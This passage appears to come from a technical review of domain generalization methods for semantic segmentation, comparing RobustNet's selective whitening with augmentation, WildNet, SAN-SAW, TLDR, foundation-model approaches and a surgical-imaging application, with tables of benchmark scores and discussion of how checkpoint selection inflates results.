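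The same difficulty arises with checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training. Performance on unseen streets fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, so picking the one that does best on the test streets inflates the score. Schwonberg and colleagues found that none of the earlier papers clearly described how it chose a checkpoint. For each of their own networks trained on SYNTHIA, they therefore reported one score from the checkpoint that did best on Cityscapes and another from the checkpoint that did best on held-out SYNTHIA images. Choosing the checkpoint on Cityscapes raised the score by 0.5 to 4.7 points, depending on the combination of augmentations. The largest of these gaps exceeds the total gain from adding the whitening loss to IBN-Net.

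Choosing checkpoints using only the training domains remains a problem in recent work in other fields. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports that, with three generalization techniques combined, this method captured about 53 per cent of the available gain in one test setting and 26 per cent in another. In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) held out entire training domains for validation to imitate a move to unfamiliar data, but found no consistent advantage over validating on a mixture of all the training domains in image and text classification.

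### Ordinary augmentation as a rival

RobustNet alters images to find which correlations to suppress. A simpler approach would be to train on altered images without suppressing any correlations. Schwonberg and colleagues tested how well this works by training DeepLabV2 with a ResNet-101 on SYNTHIA.

They first tried augmentations one at a time, using SYNTHIA to choose checkpoints. Replacing plain resizing with random crops raised the Cityscapes score from 29.3 to 35.4 per cent, a gain about as large as those reported for many published methods. Adding blur raised it to 37.0. Adding colour jitter lowered it to 34.2, although jitter and blur are the two alterations RobustNet uses to identify style.

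They then took the five most promising augmentations and trained a network on each of the 32 possible combinations. This full factorial design let them estimate the effect of each augmentation and the interaction between each pair. On Cityscapes, every estimated interaction was negative, so two augmentations together gave less than the sum of their separate effects, though no single interaction was statistically significant. All five together scored 31.9, worse than cropping alone. The best combination was crops of varying size with elastic distortion, which bends small parts of the image. Both change an image's geometry but not its colours.

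That combination reached 39.5 per cent, which the paper's abstract compares with 40.9 for the best earlier method. But the 39.5 comes from a checkpoint chosen by its score on Cityscapes. Without that selection the figure is 37.8, and the gap grows from 1.4 points to 3.1, unless checkpoints for the earlier methods were chosen in the same way.

RobustNet scored 37.2 per cent in the comparison, about the same as two well-chosen augmentations. The 0.6-point difference is no evidence that augmentation is better than the whitening loss. Choi and colleagues published no results for a network trained on SYNTHIA alone, so the 37.2 presumably comes from somebody else's run, and RobustNet normally uses a different version of DeepLab. The two approaches can also be combined, and RobustNet's own training already includes crops and rescaling. It would be more informative to test the whitening loss together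 with the best augmentations. Changing the network made a bigger difference than either approach, as DAFormer scored 42.6 per cent with only random crops.

### Other countries, fog and night

In *Empirical Generalization Study*, Piva, de Geus and Dubbelman (2023) tested RobustNet on three datasets that its developers had not used. WildDash contains hazardous scenes from around the world, IDD shows streets in Indian cities, and KITTI comes from a single German city. They mainly wanted to know whether domain generalization or domain adaptation works better on unfamiliar streets. They trained every method on labelled Cityscapes images, using the same network, a ResNet-101 with a modified DeepLabV2. The two adaptation methods, SAC and ProDA, also trained on 25,000 unlabelled images from BDD-100K and Mapillary, but none from the three test datasets.

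| Method | WildDash | IDD | KITTI | Mean | Mean when the labelled images are Mapillary's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.9 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| RobustNet | 38.1 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
| SAC | 44.2 | 51.0 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| ProDA | 50.9 | 55.7 | 61.6 | 56.1 | 56.8 |

RobustNet improved on the baseline by 5.2 points, and ProDA by 14.1. ProDA slightly outperformed a network trained with labels for all three training datasets, which averaged 55.5. The shared network put RobustNet at some disadvantage. Piva, de Geus and Dubbelman report in their *Supplementary Material* that RobustNet averaged 50.8 with its usual DeepLabV3+, still well below ProDA. Unlabelled street photographs are cheap to collect, so anyone who can gather a varied set has a better option than RobustNet, even if the photographs do not come from where the network will be used.

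The 5.2 points probably overstate the effect of whitening. RobustNet's figures in the table include class balancing, which gives rare classes more attention during training. Without it, RobustNet averaged 45.1 and only equalled the baseline on KITTI. It also beat the baseline on Cityscapes by 4.8 points, whereas it scored slightly below it there in the original experiments with a single training dataset. The two networks must therefore have differed in more than the whitening loss.

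The last column of the table is the most useful for deciding when to apply RobustNet. A network trained without any special method on Mapillary's photographs, which come from many cameras around the world, averaged 52.0, more than RobustNet achieved when trained on Cityscapes. Adding RobustNet to the Mapillary training lowered the average to 48.5. Piva and colleagues suggest that a varied dataset has no dominant style for the method to estimate and suppress. This fits RobustNet's purpose of reducing reliance on a look that the training images share, so the method makes most sense when the labelled images are few and alike.

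RobustNet's benefit also depends on the conditions, which averages over a dataset do not show. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supplemental Material for "SiamDoGe"*, scored Cityscapes-trained networks on ACDC, a collection of driving photographs taken in bad conditions. RobustNet reached 64.6 per cent in fog, against 45.7 for an ordinary DeepLabV3+. It was ahead by 8 points in snow and 4 in rain, but at night it scored 23.2 against 25.0. Wu and colleagues copied the ordinary network's scores from the paper that introduced ACDC, so the small deficit at night may not be real, but the contrast with the gain in fog is too large to dismiss. Fog resembles the jitter and blur used in training, while darkness lit by headlamps and street lights affects different parts of a scene differently.

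In the hand-picked pictures that Bou examined, RobustNet labelled the night sky as building, detected cars where there were none, and labelled odd patches of a dark road as car. Low sun did little harm in one picture, but in another the network labelled buildings as vegetation and the sky as building. Bou saw many more inconsistencies when the network was trained on GTAV, which fits that version's ACDC scores of 32.6 per cent in fog and 6.3 per cent at night.

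## Where style removal falls short, and what WildNet and later methods do

### Content lost with the style

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2022), in *WildNet*, doubt that style and content separate as neatly as RobustNet assumes. A feature correlation that changes with the light may also help to distinguish a pavement from a road, and if whitening removes it, the network must label the scene from incomplete features. They also argue that a network trained on GTAV overfits to the game's cars, houses and pedestrians as well as to its colours, and that whitening does not correct the overfitting to content. The group, at Yonsei University in Seoul, is separate from Choo's.

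WildNet adds variety instead of removing style. At each training step the network receives a labelled street image and a random picture from ImageNet, without its label. The method has four parts.

Feature stylization gives the street image's features the channel statistics of the ImageNet picture:

$$z^{sw}=\sigma(z^w)\,\frac{z^s-\mu(z^s)}{\sigma(z^s)}+\mu(z^w).$$

Here $z^s$ and $z^w$ are the features of the street image and the ImageNet picture, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each channel. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 on the street image, and mean 5 and standard deviation 2 on the other picture. A value of 3 is two standard deviations above the street mean, so it becomes 5 + 2 × 2 = 9. The same formula applies at every position, so the scene keeps its layout.

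The fraction in the formula is instance normalization. WildNet applies the full formula at the same three places in the network where RobustNet normalizes. It therefore varies the means and variances that instance normalization removes, but does not directly change the correlations that RobustNet suppresses.

Content extension uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar vectors to things that belong together and dissimilar vectors to things that do not. An extra output branch turns the features at each position into a vector of length one. For position i of the street image, the loss is

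$$\mathcal L_i=-\log\frac{\psi(z_i^s,z_i^+)}{\psi(z_i^s,z_i^+)+\sum_{j:\,y_j\ne y_i}\psi(z_i^s,z_j^{sw})},\qquad \psi(a,b)=e^{a\cdot b/0.07}.$$

The vector $z_i^s$ should resemble $z_i^+$, and the sum runs over positions whose class differs from position i's. Dividing similarities by 0.07 makes the loss sensitive to small changes in them. For example, raising a similarity by 0.1 multiplies ψ by about 4.2.

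Lee and colleagues apply this loss twice. In one version, $z_i^+$ is the stylized vector from the same position, which trains the network to represent the same content similarly when the style changes. In the other, $z_i^+$ comes from a store of 393,216 vectors taken from ImageNet pictures. The method picks the stored vector closest to the stylized one and pulls the street vector towards it. These pictures have no pixel labels, so the method relies on similar vectors having similar meanings. For example, a bicycle wheel in the street image might match one in an ImageNet picture.

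Style extension trains the network to predict the correct labels from the stylized features as well as the original ones, using the ordinary segmentation loss. Without this training, a network that labelled a scene well could fail on the stylized features, even though the objects are in the same places.

Consistency regularization penalizes the network for predicting different class probabilities from the original and the stylized features. If the network gives a road pixel a 90 per cent chance of being road in one case and 60 per cent in the other, the gap adds to the loss even though both labels are right.

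WildNet uses the stylization layers, the extra branch and the store of vectors only during training, so it adds no overhead when the network runs.

### What the extra pictures contribute

Trained on GTAV with a ResNet-50, WildNet scored 44.62 per cent on Cityscapes, 5.8 points more than RobustNet in the same team's runs. It led by 2.8 points on BDD-100K and 5.7 on Mapillary, and it lost nothing on GTAV itself. The team added the losses one after another:

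| Losses in training | Cityscapes | Mean of five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation only (baseline) | 35.16 | 39.06 |
| With content extension | 41.25 | 43.46 |
| With style extension as well | 43.61 | 45.48 |
| With consistency as well (WildNet) | 44.62 | 46.33 |

The first step's gain of 4.4 points in the mean is weaker evidence for the value of varied content than Lee and colleagues suggest, because the step also introduces stylized features and trains the network to match them with the originals, which teaches it about style. When the team left out only the match with ImageNet content, the mean was still 44.98, so the borrowed content accounts for 1.35 of the 7.27 points. Its effect was largest on Mapillary, at 3.4 points, and it made no useful difference on BDD-100K. Mapillary has the most varied streets of the three sets of photographs, so the pattern fits the argument about content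 even though the average effect is small.

The method also needs few ImageNet images. With only ten, the five-dataset mean was 44.60, more than three quarters of the way from the baseline to the full result. With a thousand, it was 45.45. The team also stylized the features without ImageNet statistics, multiplying the street image's own means and standard deviations by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and the mean was 43.54. Most of the benefit seems to come from disturbing the features and training the network to handle the changes, and less from the variety of the ImageNet images.

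Borrowing content from ImageNet may make similar classes harder to tell apart. For example, Lee and colleagues show a rider in a hat whose nearest ImageNet match was a person in a hat. Pulling such vectors together may blur the line between riders and pedestrians, which Cityscapes treats as separate classes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this risk but do not measure how often it causes errors.

Schwonberg and Gottschalk object to using extra real images. Training on GTAV is meant to test how well a network copes with the real world without having seen it, and a method that uses real photographs during training partly avoids that test. They accept the practice as pragmatic but think it undermines comparisons with methods that don't use extra real images. Lee and colleagues had argued that using ImageNet adds effectively no extra data, since nearly every segmentation network, including RobustNet,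 already starts from weights trained on it.

WildNet's own results leave the size of the advantage uncertain. If real photographs helped mainly by supplying missing realism, they should help less when the labelled images are already photographs. This held on Mapillary, where WildNet's lead over the team's run of RobustNet shrank from 5.7 points to 1.8 when both were trained on Cityscapes, but on BDD-100K the lead stayed at 2.7. Later methods suggest that the extra images are not essential. In Schwonberg and Gottschalk's comparison of networks trained on GTAV, the best method using a ResNet-101 with ImageNet weights is CSDS, which takes styles from ImageNet pictures and averages 48.0 per cent over the three sets of photographs. SRMA, which is not on their list of methods with extra images, averages 47.7 per cent.

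### Normalizing without regard to class

Instance normalization and whitening use statistics computed over all the pixels of an image, whatever those pixels show. Suppose a channel has the value 1 on road and 3 on buildings. In an image that is half road and half building, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalization changes the road value to −1. In an image that is nine tenths road and one tenth building, the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so the road value becomes −0.33. The road looks the same in both images, but its normalized value differs because buildings fill less of the second image.

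Peng, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic-Aware Domain Generalized Segmentation*, argue that such global alignment can make well-separated classes overlap. Their method, SAN-SAW, makes both normalization and whitening depend on class. To normalize, the network first predicts roughly where each class is in the image. It then rescales the features in each region by that region's own statistics and applies a scale and an offset learned for that class. All images share these learned values, so road features should end up in the same part of feature space whatever else is in the picture.

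For the whitening, Peng and colleagues use the classifier's weights to find which channels matter most to each class. They form groups that each contain one channel per class, and decorrelate channels only within a group. Channels tied to different classes respond to different parts of the image, so decorrelating them should remove little content. The method does this only for the four most common classes, because four worked best.

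Trained on GTAV with a ResNet-50, SAN-SAW scored 39.75 per cent on Cityscapes, about three points above RobustNet's published result and five below WildNet's. It used no extra images and lost only 0.19 points on GTAV, whereas RobustNet lost 1.85 in the same team's tests. Most of the improvement came from the class-aware normalization, which reached 38.92 on Cityscapes without the whitening. The normalization has to remain in the network after training, and it relies on an accurate rough prediction, which is least certain on the unfamiliar images where the method should help. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their features may still contain cues specific to the training set.

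### Texture worth keeping

The experiments with smoothed street images had already suggested that segmentation needs texture. Kim and colleagues base their method, TLDR, on this idea. Road, pavement and terrain, such as grass verges, are all flat areas with similar outlines and neighbours. When the researchers plotted features of the three classes, the edge features overlapped, while the Gram matrices formed separate clusters. They conclude that a network has to use texture to tell these classes apart accurately, so it should learn texture that still works in new settings instead of discarding it.

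TLDR trains on each street image twice, once as it is and once repainted in the style of a random ImageNet picture. The repainted copy teaches shape, because its textures are mostly false, and the original teaches texture. To keep the network from memorizing GTAV's textures, a further loss compares its Gram matrices with those of a frozen copy of the ImageNet network and penalizes the difference:

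$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{TR}}=\sum_l\frac{u_l}{C_lH_lW_l}\,\|G_I^{\,l}-G_T^{\,l}\|_2 .$$

Here $G_I^{\,l}$ and $G_T^{\,l}$ are the Gram matrices at layer l of the frozen network and the network being trained, and the weights $u_l$ decrease with depth. RobustNet pushes selected correlations towards zero, whereas this loss pushes the closely related Gram matrix entries towards their values before training on the game images.

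Another loss pulls the Gram matrix of the repainted image towards that of the picture that supplied the style. It applies only to entries that the repainting raised by more than 0.1. Kim and colleagues modelled this selection on RobustNet's mask, but here the network learns the selected entries instead of suppressing them.

TLDR reached 46.51 per cent on Cityscapes with a ResNet-50, 1.9 points above WildNet. With a ResNet-101, training on repainted images alone gave 39.48 per cent, adding the originals raised this to 43.62, and adding the two texture losses raised it to 47.58. Compared with training on repainted images alone, TLDR reduced the share of pavement misclassified as road from 27.6 to 19.6 per cent. This shows that texture helps, but it does not measure how much texture RobustNet discards. TLDR also uses ImageNet pictures, so Schwonberg and Gottschalk's objection applies to it too.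 Kim and colleagues add that texture differs between datasets more for some classes than for others, and their method does not account for this.

### Where the task stands

In Schwonberg and Gottschalk's October 2025 survey, ResNet-101 models trained on GTAV average 38.0 per cent across Cityscapes, BDD-100K and Mapillary with RobustNet, 42.4 with SAN-SAW, 44.9 with WildNet and 47.1 with TLDR. Peng and colleagues got an average of 40.15 for RobustNet on the same network, so about two points of any gap may come from differences in training. The survey's leading method, CSDS, averages only 0.9 points more than TLDR, which dates from early 2023.

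The large gains have come from foundation models, large networks pre-trained on very broad data. SoRA, which averages 68.3 per cent, starts from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. SoRA splits DINOv2's weight matrices into components and trains only the smallest. Its developers found that the large components hold general knowledge, which stays intact while the network learns to segment from GTAV.

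The 30 points between RobustNet and SoRA are not a measure of the two methods, because the networks differ in size, design and pre-training. *Exploiting Domain Properties in Language-Driven Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* offers a way to see how much this matters. The paper introduces a method called DPMFormer and compares it with two others on two pre-trained networks. One is a medium-sized version of CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, and the other is EVA02-CLIP, a larger relative. These are averages over the same three datasets after training on GTAV:

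| Method | CLIP, medium | EVA02-CLIP, large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLTSeg | 49.17 | 63.50 | 14.33 |
| TQDM | 54.97 | 66.05 | 11.08 |
| DPMFormer | 58.14 | 67.07 | 8.93 |

Changing the network raised the scores by 9 to 14 points, while changing the method made a difference of up to 9 points on the medium network and less than 4 on the large one. The choice of method apparently matters less when pre-training is better. The objection to extra real images applies even more strongly here, since web collections probably include many street photographs.

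Method still matters on a small network. *LASA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a ResNet-50, as RobustNet did, but with frozen CLIP weights and a newer decoder. Without LASA's own components, this network averages 44.6 per cent on the three sets of photographs, compared with 43.0 for WildNet with the same size of network. The full method averages 54.9. It uses descriptions such as "a car in rain" to shift the features of each class towards particular conditions, so the change of style depends on what each pixel shows.

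Night images remain hard to segment. On those in ACDC, RobustNet trained on GTAV scored 6.3 per cent, WildNet 8.3 and LASA 23.7. Zhu and colleagues had already reached 14.1 before adding their own components, so CLIP and the newer decoder account for a good part of LASA's improvement.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored 70.62 per cent in *Hierarchical Prompt Injector for Domain Generalization Segmentation*, one of the higher recent results for training on synthetic images and testing on real ones. They combine two frozen foundation models and supply text about the parts of objects, such as a rider's round helmet above the handlebars. A helmet's shape varies less between datasets than its colour, and a description of one part can still fit when another object hides the rest.

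### Where selective whitening is still in use

Later methods have surpassed RobustNet's scores, but some still use its way of finding style. DPMFormer follows RobustNet in altering training images with strong colour jitter and blur, and also adds noise. Sungha Choi also applied the idea to test-time adaptation, in which a network adapts to unlabelled images during use. His 2022 work on shift-agnostic weight regularization and TTN, a 2023 method with Choo as a co-author, both use altered images to find the parts of a network that are sensitive to domain shift.

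The whitening loss itself reappears in *RobustSurg*, a method for labelling organs and instruments in images from inside the body. Colour and lighting vary there with the camera, the hospital and the amount of blood or smoke. The method first restores some of what instance normalization removed. If F is the original feature map and $\tilde F$ the normalized one, the restored map is

$$\tilde F^+=\tilde F+\alpha\odot(F-\tilde F),$$

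where α holds one learned weight per channel. A weight of zero keeps the channel normalized, and a weight of one brings back the original. An additional loss favours weights that make the network's predictions more certain. The selective whitening loss then acts on the restored features.

The researchers trained on gall bladder operations from Strasbourg and tested on operations from two German hospitals. In separate experiments, they trained on endoscope images taken in white light and tested on images taken in narrow-band light, which uses a few wavelengths to bring out blood vessels. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

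| Test images | Baseline | RobustNet | RobustSurg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gall bladder, first hospital | 44.48 | 45.61 | 48.55 |
| Gall bladder, second hospital | 40.96 | 45.63 | 50.40 |
| Polyps, narrow-band light | 64.28 | 70.24 | 78.30 |
| Barrett's oesophagus, narrow-band light | 60.73 | 71.36 | 86.91 |

The paper's headline gain of nearly 23 per cent is relative, and corresponds to 9.4 points at the second hospital. Each hospital contributed 150 frames from a single operation, so the results in these two rows may reflect differences between two patients as much as between two hospitals. The colour jitter that RobustNet trains with resembles a change of light more closely than a change of hospital. RobustNet gained 6.0 and 10.6 points over the baseline when the light changed, compared with 1.1 and 4.7 at the hospitals.

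The results on white-light images also bear on WildNet's point about lost content. On these familiar images, RobustNet scored 3 to 4 points below the baseline, while RobustSurg matched or beat it. IBN-Net, which normalizes but does not whiten, fell further below the baseline, by 4 points on polyps and 11 on Barrett's oesophagus. In these tests, normalization seems to have lowered scores more than selective whitening did.
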